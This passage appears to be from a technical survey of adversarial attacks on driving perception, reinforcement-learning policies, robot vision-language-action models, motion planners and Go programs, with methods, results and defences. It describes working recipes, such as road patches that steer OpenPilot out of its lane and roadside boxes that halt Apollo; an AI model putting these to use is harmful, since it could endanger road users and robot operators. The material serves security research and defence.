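If an attack has five chances, each with a 50% probability of success, it hides a sign with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, and fakes one with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. Both attacks would score 50% on the usual measure, which averages over frames. An attack would need to succeed on about 87% of the individual chances to hide a sign half the time, but on only about 13% to fake a sign half the time.

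An attack's average success rate can be misleading even without any randomness. In an example from the slides, an attack always fails during the first half of the car's approach and always succeeds during the second. Its average success rate is 50%, but it never hides a sign, because the car has already stored the sign by the time the attack starts working. The same attack always succeeds in faking a sign.

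Assuming independence exaggerates the difference. Successive views show the same print in the same light, so an attack that works at one moment is likely to work at the next. If all five chances always succeeded or failed together, hiding and faking would each succeed 50% of the time. Real cases probably fall between this extreme and full independence.

The number of chances also depends on speed. Suppose a car can read a sign over the last 30 metres and needs one second to store it. It has about 13 chances to store the sign at 5 miles an hour, the speed of the commercial tests, but only about two at 35 miles an hour. If an attack has an independent 50% chance of succeeding each time, it would hide the sign 25% of the time at 35 miles an hour but almost never at 5. The slow drives may therefore have made the cars look harder to fool than they would be on a road.

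Memory can't fully explain why the cars resisted the attacks. The one car model that did not keep the sign in the memory test still resisted every attack, and the car whose stop-sign function failed had a memory. Differences between the commercial detectors and the surrogates probably mattered too, but the tests did not establish the causes.

Even attackers who have a detector's weights succeed much less often once the system's memory of signs is taken into account. The group recalculated earlier white-box results for hiding signs this way and got success rates of 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. In the slides, one of these rates falls from about 56% to about 7%. According to the slides, a design change can add more than 20 points to an attack's average success rate but only 1 point to its success over a whole approach. For example, if an attack has five independent chances and must succeed on every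 one to hide the sign, raising its success rate per chance from 20% to 40% raises the probability of hiding the sign from almost zero to 1%.

### Fake signs have to work early

A later study supports the prediction that faking a sign is easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that look like street art or advertisements but that detectors identify as traffic signs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the fake stop sign was real, compared with 90% for a genuine one. The researchers drove two commercial cars past posters that imitated a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign, ten times for each scenario. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

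This is far above the 6.67% for hiding signs, but memory may not explain all of the difference, because the attacks also used a different method to make patterns and imitated other signs. The test again relied on the display, so it does not show that either car slowed down.

Ma's group tested the effect on driving in simulation, with ten runs per attack. The virtual car stopped for the new fake stop sign in every run and never stopped for any of three earlier fakes. The group attributes the difference mainly to distance. In a separate outdoor comparison, a detector recognised one of the earlier fakes only within about 15 metres but recognised the new one from as far as 30. A single false detection may be enough to put a false sign on the dashboard, but to affect driving it has to happen while the car still has time to react.

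### An overstated threat, or the wrong attacker?

These results could mean that researchers overstated the threat. Papers presented a high rate of missed detections as a danger to road users, but that inference was wrong for the stop-sign attacks in the simulation. The car tests also support this reading, since 28 of 30 combinations had no effect.

The other interpretation is that researchers had tested the wrong kind of attack, one designed to fool a detector in as many frames as possible. An attacker who wants a crash needs errors only over a few metres of road. When Wang and colleagues optimised their attack for those metres, cars that had always stopped at the sign began to run it, in some settings every time.

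Both readings are partly right, because they concern different claims. There is strong evidence that the share of missed frames does not reliably predict what a car will do, but much weaker evidence on whether cars are safe. The redesigned attacks succeeded only in simulation, against detectors whose weights the attacker had, while the commercial cars were tested only against older attacks that relied on transfer. Neither study tried a redesigned attack on a commercial car, the test that would best separate the two readings. The 97% success rate of fake signs makes it hard to argue that commercial recognition systems are robust, although the signs' effect on real braking has not been measured.

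Researchers have since begun to measure how cars drive under attack. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, cite the 2023 simulation as a main reason to test attacks on moving physical vehicles. Their vehicles, however, are small research models that follow a track at walking pace. *Beyond Crash* (2026) counts the stop signs and red lights that a simulated car runs under attack, and it also tests a small physical car.

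## What changes when the attacked network chooses actions?

The stop-sign attacks targeted a detector, which only describes the scene while other parts of the system control the driving. In many game-playing programs, robots and experimental cars, a neural network chooses the actions. This network, called a policy, takes what the agent observes, such as a camera image, and outputs the agent's next action. An attacker can still perturb the image or place a patch in the scene, but whether the attack succeeds depends on what happens over many steps.

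### Two objectives

An untargeted attack on a classifier solves

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

It involves one image x, one perturbation δ and one correct label y. An attack on a policy π solves

minimise E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ] subject to ‖δₜ‖∞ ≤ ε, where aₜ = π(oₜ + δₜ).

Here oₜ is the observation at step t, δₜ is the perturbation added to it, and aₜ is the action the policy then chooses. The reward rₜ measures how well the agent is doing, for instance by the points it scores in a game, and E averages over chance events. Each action affects the next observation, so the attacker can't treat the images as unrelated. For example, the tenth perturbation has to work on an image that depends on how the agent responded to the first nine.

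The second objective contains no correct label. Several actions may be equally good, and a bad one may cost nothing if the agent has time to correct it. An attack could therefore change most of an agent's actions without lowering its total reward, or change a single action and lose it the game. (An opponent can also lower the reward just by how it behaves, without altering any image.)

### How a small steering error adds up

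Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second with 0.9 metres to spare on each side of its lane, and an attack makes it head 0.5 degrees off course. It drifts sideways at

20 × sin(0.5°) ≈ 0.17 metres per second.

At 20 camera frames a second, one bad frame lasts 0.05 seconds and moves the car less than 1 centimetre sideways, and the next clean frame lets the system steer back. The car leaves its lane if the error lasts about five seconds, or roughly a hundred frames in a row, but the same number of bad frames scattered over an hour's drive would do no harm.

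Errors can also compound. If the attack keeps the wheels turned and the heading error grows by 0.5 degrees every second, the car drifts about 0.087·t² metres sideways in t seconds. It then crosses the 0.9-metre margin after 3.2 seconds instead of 5.2.

A real car responds even less to a single frame. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) calculated that, at 45 miles an hour (about 20 metres per second), one successfully attacked frame moves a car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The steering in their system can turn only 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second, so the car's heading can't change much before the next frame arrives.

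### Attacking every frame of a game

Early attacks on policies ignored the links between steps. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the fast gradient sign method to each frame separately. They attacked policies for four Atari games, trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms, which improve a policy by trial and error. The attack needs a label, so they treated the policy's preferred action as correct and raised the loss on it.

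With ε = 0.001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the attack often cut the score by half or more. That change is about a quarter of one brightness level, too small for an ordinary image file to store, so an attacker would have to alter the pixel values just before they enter the network.

The group also tried a budget that limits the sum of all changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels. In one frame of Pong, the best perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. Perturbations computed on a different policy for the same game also lowered scores, but by less, and by less still when that policy was trained with a different algorithm.

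### Attacking only at chosen moments

In Pong, a wrong move matters most when the ball is about to reach the paddle. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this to attack less often. An episode of L steps has 2ᴸ possible sets of steps to attack, far too many to compare, so they relied on a simple measure:

c(s) = max_a π(s, a) − min_a π(s, a).

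Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. If the probabilities of three actions are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, c is 0.96, and the choice probably matters. If they are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, c is 0.03. The attacker perturbs the frame when c exceeds a threshold, using the Carlini-Wagner attack to make the policy's least preferred action its most preferred.

On average across five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. Because c measures how strongly the policy favours an action, not how much a mistake would lower the score, an attack that used a better measure might need even fewer steps.

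Lin and colleagues also tried to steer the agent into a chosen state. They trained a second network to predict the frames that would follow a series of actions, then repeated this procedure at every step:

1. Sample 2,000 series of actions and keep the 400 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the target state. Sample again around those, and after several rounds choose the best series.
2. Perturb the current frame so that the policy takes the first action in the series.
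3. Let the game produce the next frame, and plan again from there.

Replanning at each step lets the attacker recover from a perturbation that failed. In three of the five games, the attack reached more than 70% of targets fewer than 40 steps away. It did worse in the other two, where randomly appearing enemies made the future harder to predict. The targets were states that the agent could reach through random actions, and they were not chosen for being harmful. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can steer an agent, but it doesn't establish that steering can lead to disaster.

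### Painted lines on a simulated road

An attacker who paints a road can't compute a new perturbation for each frame. One pattern has to work throughout the car's approach, including from positions the car reaches only because of the pattern.

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on roads in the driving simulator CARLA. Their main target was a policy, trained to imitate human drivers, that turns a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left" directly into steering, throttle and brake. They could not compute gradients through the simulator, so they tested each pattern by running a whole drive, which took 20 to 40 seconds. Trying every arrangement of two lines on a coarse grid would have taken 12,960 drives for each scenario.

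They used Bayesian optimisation instead. After a number of random trials, this method fits a statistical model that predicts how well each untried pattern would work and how uncertain that prediction is. If the best score so far is y_max, it next tries the pattern δ with the highest expected improvement,

E[ max(0, f(δ) − y_max) ],

where f(δ) is the pattern's unknown score. It then updates the model with the result and repeats.

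The group compared three ways of scoring a drive. For each score, the table gives the percentage of 600 drives in which the car entered the opposite lane. The last column gives the percentage that ended in a collision on the right turn.

| What the attack maximised | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn | Collision on right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles towards one side | 81.8 | 1.0 | 24.5 | 9.5 |
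| Distance from the normal path | 35.4 | 76.2 | 40.2 | 24.0 |
| Total difference from normal steering angles | 99.8 | 77.3 | 100 | 95.2 |

Summing the steering angles failed on the straight road because the policy had learned to steer back after being displaced, as its training included drives that began from displaced positions. If an attack makes the car steer 5 degrees left for two frames and the policy then steers 5 degrees right for two, the angles sum to zero even though the car has left its path. The absolute differences from straight driving sum to 20 degrees, so the search can use them to detect the pattern's effect.

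These percentages describe the patterns tried during a search, and an attacker needs only one that works. But the study attacked policies trained in an early version of the same simulator and did not test painted patterns on a real road. Making the car follow a different route without a crash or lane violation was also much harder. Success rates ranged from 0% for making it turn left instead of going straight to 25.9% for making it go straight instead of turning right.

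### A dirty patch on the road

Sato and colleagues attacked OpenPilot's lane-centring function, a system already in use. It detects the lane lines, plans a path between them and steers along it. Their patch looked like a repaired stretch of road with pale stains and left the real lane lines visible. They assumed that the attacker had the same system as the victim.

To compute the patch, they needed only one recording of an ordinary drive along the road:

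1. Convert the recorded frames to a bird's-eye view and paste in the current patch.
2. Run the lane-centring system on the first frame to get a steering angle.
3. Calculate where that steering would put the car, and shift and rotate the next frame to match the new position.
4. Continue through the recording, average the gradients from all the frames and update the patch.

The steering calculation itself has no usable gradient, so the attack maximises how sharply the planned path bends to one side.

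An attack counted as successful if the car crossed the lane boundary within 2.5 seconds, the study's figure for a driver's average reaction time. To cross it, the car had to move 0.735 metres sideways on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. In 80 scenarios built from real driving footage, at least 97.5% of attacks succeeded, in about 0.9 seconds on average.

The new attack, which optimises over the trajectory, succeeded 66% of the time with a 12-metre patch, while expectation over transformation, applied to random views of a single frame with the same loss, never succeeded. With a 36-metre patch, the rates were 100% and 50%. The comparison probably favours the new attack somewhat, because the motion model used to compute its patches was also used to judge whether they succeeded. But in a separate driving simulator, a 70-metre patch caused a crash from all 18 starting positions tested.

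Neither physical test combined a full-size patch with a moving car. In one, a printed patch on a paper road at one-twelfth scale caused OpenPilot's camera and software to output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the intended 23.4. In the other, researchers put no patch on the road and fed the false lane positions directly into the software of a real Toyota travelling at 28 miles an hour. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten attacked runs and in none of ten normal runs. Automatic emergency braking never engaged, and the collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.

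Simple defences such as compressing or blurring the image did not help. At settings that still allowed normal driving, the attack's success rate remained at 99% or more.

### Patches against robot policies

Since 2025, researchers have turned to vision-language-action models, which extend vision-language models to control robots. They take camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and output the arm's next movements. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, attacked three of these models with patches covering 5% of the image. Like the encoder attacks on vision-language models, the attack needs only the encoder's weights. The patches change the encoder's representation of the image and how that representation relates to the words of the instruction.

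They tested the models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over all four task groups and for the Long group alone.

| Policy | All: no patch | All: noise patch | All: adversarial | Long: no patch | Long: noise patch | Long: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 51.9 | 25.1 | 0.0 |
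| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2 | 85.7 | 35.2 | 95.1 | 71.9 | 13.6 |
| π0 | 85.4 | 80.6 | 53.9 | 59.2 | 48.1 | 29.3 |

For OpenVLA, a patch of random noise caused a 21-point drop, so the adversarial pattern accounts for the other 53 points. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and the group pasted a separate patch into each camera's image. A single printed patch could not do this, so the figures for those two models are weaker evidence about a physical attack.

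All the patches came to look a little like robot arms. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoders rely too heavily on the arm's appearance, because an arm takes up much of nearly every training picture. They did not test this by changing the training pictures.

### What happens after the patch is removed?

A classifier returns to its usual answer once a patch disappears, but a robot must continue from wherever the attack left it. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often OpenVLA-OFT could still finish its task. They used the patch attack from Xu's group, which lowered success on the Long tasks from 91% to 9% when the patch stayed in view throughout.

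They then removed the patch at different times after it began to affect the arm's movements, and let the same policy continue with clean images. For comparison, they ran the tasks with a noise patch, and with artificial errors as large as those the adversarial patch caused, always in one random direction. The figures are percentages of Long tasks completed after the disturbance ended.

| Disturbance ended | Adversarial patch | Artificial errors | Noise patch |
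|---|---|---|---|
| At the first clear effect | 77.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 |
| 0.4 seconds later | 70.7 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| 0.8 seconds later | 64.9 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| 2 seconds later | 36.2 | 87.0 | 95.7 |

Without any disturbance, the policy completed all of these tasks. The artificial errors were as large as the patch's and more consistent in direction, yet the policy usually corrected them, so something other than size or consistent direction must make the patch's errors harder to correct. It may be that the patch's errors change with the scene as the arm moves, unlike the artificial ones, but Wu and colleagues did not identify the cause.

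Every failed attempt ended because the robot ran out of steps, and no object left the work area, so some attempts might have succeeded with more time.

### Defences for robot policies

Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's image encoder to represent a patched image as the original encoder represents the clean one. This raised average task success under their own attack from 0% to 34%, and lowered success by about 1.5 points when no patch was present. Under that attack, success reached 60.6% on the best group of tasks but only 8.8% on the Long tasks. Under an earlier attack designed for OpenVLA, success on the Long tasks was 2.6%.

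Wu and colleagues tested how quickly a defence has to act. They trained an additional set of weights on states that attacks had caused, then switched it on while a new patch was still in view. On the Long tasks, success rose from 7.7% to 47.4% when the defence started 0.4 seconds after the patch took effect, but only to 20.5% when it started after 2 seconds. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning did about as well, at 48.7% and 21.8%, so the delay mattered more than the choice between the two methods. The tests covered only 26 episodes, all of which the original policy could still have completed if the patch had disappeared. The researchers also set the starting times, whereas a real defence would first have to detect the attack.

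### From simulation to real robots

Both studies took place entirely in simulation, with patches pasted into the image. In Wu's tests, the patch stayed in the same place in the image however the camera moved, whereas a real sticker on a table would shift, shrink and disappear behind the arm.

Other groups report tests on physical robots. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed one patch on a surrogate and report that it transferred to other models, including in physical trials. They support this with a bound on how far the patch must move the target's internal features:

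‖Δg‖₂ ≥ σ_min·‖Δz‖₂ − e.

Δz is the change in the surrogate's features and Δg is the change in the target's. The bound assumes that a linear map approximately turns one model's features into the other's, with e limiting the error. σ_min is the smallest factor by which the map stretches any direction. If the map flattens even one direction, σ_min is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The group found that a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features and that the best-matched directions agreed almost perfectly. These results make transfer plausible, but they provide little information about σ_min, which depends on the worst-matched direction.

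An attacker also may not know everything the robot will do. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed patch computed from only the start of a robot's movement, and reports that the patch substantially lowered task success in simulation and on real robots.

Most of these attacks only make the robot fail. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) instead aims to produce a movement the attacker chooses, using a natural-looking patch that the attacker can compute from the policy's action outputs alone. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a patch that lets the attacker choose which object the robot mishandles by changing where the same printed pattern is placed.

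## Can an attacker defeat a planner without fooling its perception?

Attacks on signs, lane markings and robot cameras make a network misread an image, but a planner can also fail when it receives an almost perfect, or even exact, description of the scene. Researchers have shown this with driving software, simulated robots and a program that plays the board game Go.

### Small errors in the list of objects

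A conventional driving planner works from a list of objects, not from the camera image. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, skipped the image and altered this list directly. They looked for the most accurate list that would still make the planner break a driving rule:

maximise m(ŷ, y) subject to r(τ) < 0.

Here y is the true sequence of scenes, ŷ is the sequence the planner receives, and m is a perception score that equals 1 when the two agree. The resulting drive is τ, and r(τ) is negative if the drive breaks the rule, for example by ending in a collision. The search could shift another car, rotate it or leave it out of a frame.

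Small random errors rarely cause a crash, so the search starts with a gross error and works back towards the truth:

1. Delete one other car from the list for the whole drive, and repeat this for each car. Keep the cases that cause a collision.
2. Shorten the gap by repeated halving. If the drive ends in a collision when the car is missing from second 4 onwards, but not from second 6, try second 5.
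3. Restore some of the missing detections at random, with small errors in position and direction. Keep a change only if the score rises and the drive still ends in a collision.

Label-only attacks on classifiers also work back from an error, and neither method needs gradients.

The group attacked two planners in the driving simulator CARLA. One, ObP, chooses its path by optimisation. It had to overtake a stationary car and turn left and right at junctions. The other, based on the Intelligent Driver Model, follows a set path and adjusts its speed to the car ahead. Before the attack, the group tuned the system until 100 random samples of a real detector's typical errors caused no collision in any scenario.

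The search still found collisions in all five scenarios. In the left turn, one attack left out a single detection, moved the other 389 by an average of 6 centimetres, and had a perception score of 0.98. Simple lane following was harder to disrupt. The highest-scoring attack there left out 148 of 475 detections and scored 0.81. Most attacks scored higher than the real detector did on 99% of the comparison driving scenes, so a tester who looked only at the score would have rated them as excellent perception.

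The planner mostly received perfect information about the other vehicles, but the errors clustered when the car was close to the one it hit. As in the stop-sign simulation, the outcome depended on a few frames, so an average over the whole drive is a poor guide to it.

Sadeghi and colleagues also found that these errors are isolated. When they randomly dropped or restored detections and added noise to the positions, the share of drives that still broke a rule fell quickly, while the perception score fell more slowly. Harmless errors with similar scores therefore surround each harmful one. The harmful patterns were fairly likely under a model of the detector's mistakes, but the risk also depends on how many neighbouring patterns cause the same failure, which the researchers could not calculate. They also did not show how an attacker could produce such errors on a real car. The method is more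 useful for finding a planner's weaknesses before it goes on the road than for attacking it.

### Boxes beside the road

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) gave the planner the exact position, size and type of every object. They looked for ordinary objects that would make a cautious planner stop or give up a manoeuvre for no good reason.

One of their examples takes only simple arithmetic. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, kept a margin of 0.4 metres from any stationary object. If someone puts a cardboard box just outside each edge of a lane 2.7 metres wide, the planner calculates that the free width is

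2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres.

The car is 2.11 metres wide, so the planner treats the empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car stops permanently.

To find such cases automatically, the group built a program called PlanFuzz. A developer first writes down a rule that the planner should always obey, such as "keep driving if all stationary objects are outside the lane". PlanFuzz then works as follows:

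1. Generate objects at random, and move any that break the rule's conditions to the nearest permitted place.
2. Run the planner and measure how close its code came to the decision to stop.
3. Keep the arrangements that came closest, alter and combine them, and repeat.

Step 2 is needed because a planner's output, like a classifier's label, changes all at once. If moving a box reduces the free width from 2.5 metres to 2.2, PlanFuzz can detect that the planner is now only 9 centimetres from stopping. On average, the search took 4.5 times as long without this guidance, and a general-purpose testing program found none of the flaws in 24 hours. (The group ran these comparisons from starting scenes in which PlanFuzz had already found a flaw, so they don't show how long a search takes from scratch.)

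PlanFuzz found nine flaws in three planners: seven in two versions of Apollo and two in Autoware, another open-source system. Seven of the nine could make a car stop permanently, one could otherwise keep it from reaching its destination, and one caused an emergency stop. Three flaws affected driving along a lane, three intersections, and three changing lanes or passing an obstacle. For example, two bicycles parked near a four-way stop could make Apollo wait forever, because it counted them as traffic that had arrived first. A car following closely behind could make Apollo give up a lane change even though the next lane was empty.

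In a simulation with the complete Autoware system, including perception, the car stopped about 10 metres before two roadside boxes and was still there half an hour later. The group also drove a real car manually between a cardboard box and a rubbish bin, with Autoware running but not controlling the car. Autoware detected both objects correctly and planned to stop in every recorded frame.

One of the nine flaws was probably a programming mistake, which is easy to fix. The other eight came from overcautious margins or rules, and relaxing them could cause collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink at low speed, but they did not test this. Stopping is usually safer than crashing, although an attacker could make a car stop where it blocks the exit of a fire station.

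### Opponents that win by falling over

Unlike a box beside the road, an opponent in a game can respond to everything its victim does. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained such opponents for contests between simulated robots. Each robot received the exact positions of the other's joints, and the attacker could change the positions its victim received only by moving its own robot within the rules.

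The group kept the victim's policy fixed, which makes it part of the attacker's environment. If the attacker takes action a in state s, the next state follows

T_α(s, a) = T(s, a, a_v), where a_v ∼ π_v(s).

T gives the rules of the simulated world, and a_v is the action that the victim's policy π_v chooses. The attacker has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. To solve it, the attacker needed only games against the victim, and less than 3% as many training steps as the victim had needed.

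In one contest, a runner has to reach a line while a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To check the cause, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's joint positions in the runner's observations with a fixed starting pose. The runner then beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time. It did worse than before against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of the time, so the runner normally benefits from information about its opponent. Accurate information about the adversarial blocker, however, made the runner perform worse. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the adversarial blocker's wins, because a blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1%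 of the time.

The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the match. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. It beat one victim in 88% of matches, but it beat two others in only 62% and 45%, less often than normal opponents beat them.

Training the runner against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. When the group repeated the attack on the retrained runner, the new adversary won at least as often as the old one had, this time by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Retraining may have fixed the original confusion while leaving the runner open to a cruder attack.

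### Beating KataGo with legal moves

These runners were not especially capable, and a stronger player might not have such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. KataGo receives the exact position of every stone, so an attacker can't make it misread the board.

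KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then examines how the game might continue, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

The group trained an adversary on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary used a tree search in which KataGo's network predicted KataGo's replies. This search requires access to the network's outputs but not its weights.

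An early adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the attack on the repaired program, they found a more serious exploit.

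According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the new adversary builds a small group that KataGo surrounds. The adversary then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside and captures it. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring. It typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary won every game against KataGo without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. It won 82% of games at a million visits and 72% at ten million, though each of these figures comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so extra search is not a practical defence. Even amateurs can beat the adversary.

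### Why a ring is hard to judge

KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count a large group's liberties, the network may pass a running total from stone to stone.

Suppose four stretches of a long chain have 1, 0, 2 and 0 liberties. The running total is 1, 1, 3 and 3, which is correct. If the ends join to form a ring, the total of 3 carries over to the first stretch, and each liberty counts again. After a second lap the total is 6, so a chain close to capture looks safe.

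Wu reported that the misjudgment disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even when he kept the position's other important features. He estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so learning a more complicated method of counting would have helped the network little. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

Wang and colleagues found that the weakness extended beyond KataGo. Their adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training. These rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

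### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions containing the ring attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. But after more training against repaired networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. The first alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The second replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points of the board directly. The table gives the percentage of games won by an adversary trained or retrained against each version. The 27% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*.

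| Version | Visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any repair | 4,096 | 97.3 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47 |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

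The adversaries received different amounts of training, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the repairs, but it does show that none of them stopped ring attacks. The transformer's failure weakens the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolutional networks, although the rarity of rings in training games could still be the cause.

The repairs helped, and after the nine rounds KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo, still beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096 visits.

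Another adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 network by creating positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. KataGo then could not capture one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer suggested that KataGo has many separate flaws in how it handles large rings. An adversary finds and exploits one or two of them, so training against it leaves the others in place. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed adversary took little computation. During the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, which limited how many different attacks KataGo could learn from. These results cover versions of KataGo up to May 2024 and don't rule out a later repair.

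### How the attacks compare

*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) defends policies against reward-minimising attacks by training them to do as well as possible in the worst case. This has the same form as adversarial training for a classifier, with reward in place of loss. The table compares attacks on classifiers, attacks that alter a policy's observations, and attacks on planning, including those on the simulated robots and KataGo.

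| | Classifier | Policy's observations | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Pixels, or a patch in the scene | Camera images, or a patch in the scene | The object list, roadside objects or an opponent's moves |
| What limits the attacker | A norm budget or the patch's area | The same, for every frame | A perception score, traffic rules or the rules of a game |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | Lower total reward or a failed task | A collision, a needless stop or a lost game |
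| Role of time | Usually none | Errors can add up or be corrected | Timing is often decisive, and an opponent can react |
| Access needed | Weights, queries or a surrogate | Weights, a surrogate or trial runs | Source code, simulated drives or games against a copy |
| Defences | Adversarial training, smoothing, masking | Adversarial training, a more robust encoder | Better rules and margins, training on failures, more search |

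### What carries over from image attacks?

In each of these attacks, the attacker can try thousands of variations to find a weakness because the system doesn't change in response. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defence that kept updating itself during an attack might be harder to beat, but they did not test one.

Attacks also transfer between decision-making systems. Huang and colleagues found this with game-playing policies, and the ring attack works on several Go programs. Apollo and Autoware both stop for roadside boxes, although their code is quite different. They share this flaw because their engineers made similar choices, whereas attacks transfer between neural networks because of what the networks learned.

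The clearest cases of a repaired system failing again are in Go and the robot contests, where the same attack method worked again after a repair. Neither driving study repaired its planners and attacked them again, so it is unknown whether repaired driving planners would also fail.

Norm budgets do not suit attacks on planners well. A faint change to a picture does not change its correct label, but in Go, moving one stone by one point can change the correct move completely. The boxes that stop Autoware can be more than 80 centimetres outside a narrow lane, and no limit on pixel changes describes that attack. The perception score in the object-list experiment plays a similar role to a budget, but a high score does not mean the errors are harmless.

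Patch certificates don't help either, because they protect against wrong labels and the detector already labels the roadside boxes correctly. A useful guarantee would have to cover the planner's decisions. PlanFuzz can find cases where a planner breaks a rule but can't prove that there are none. Likewise, an adversary that beats KataGo shows only that KataGo's worst-case performance is at least that bad. Calculating the true worst case would mean finding the best possible opponent, which is infeasible in a game with about 10¹⁷² possible positions.
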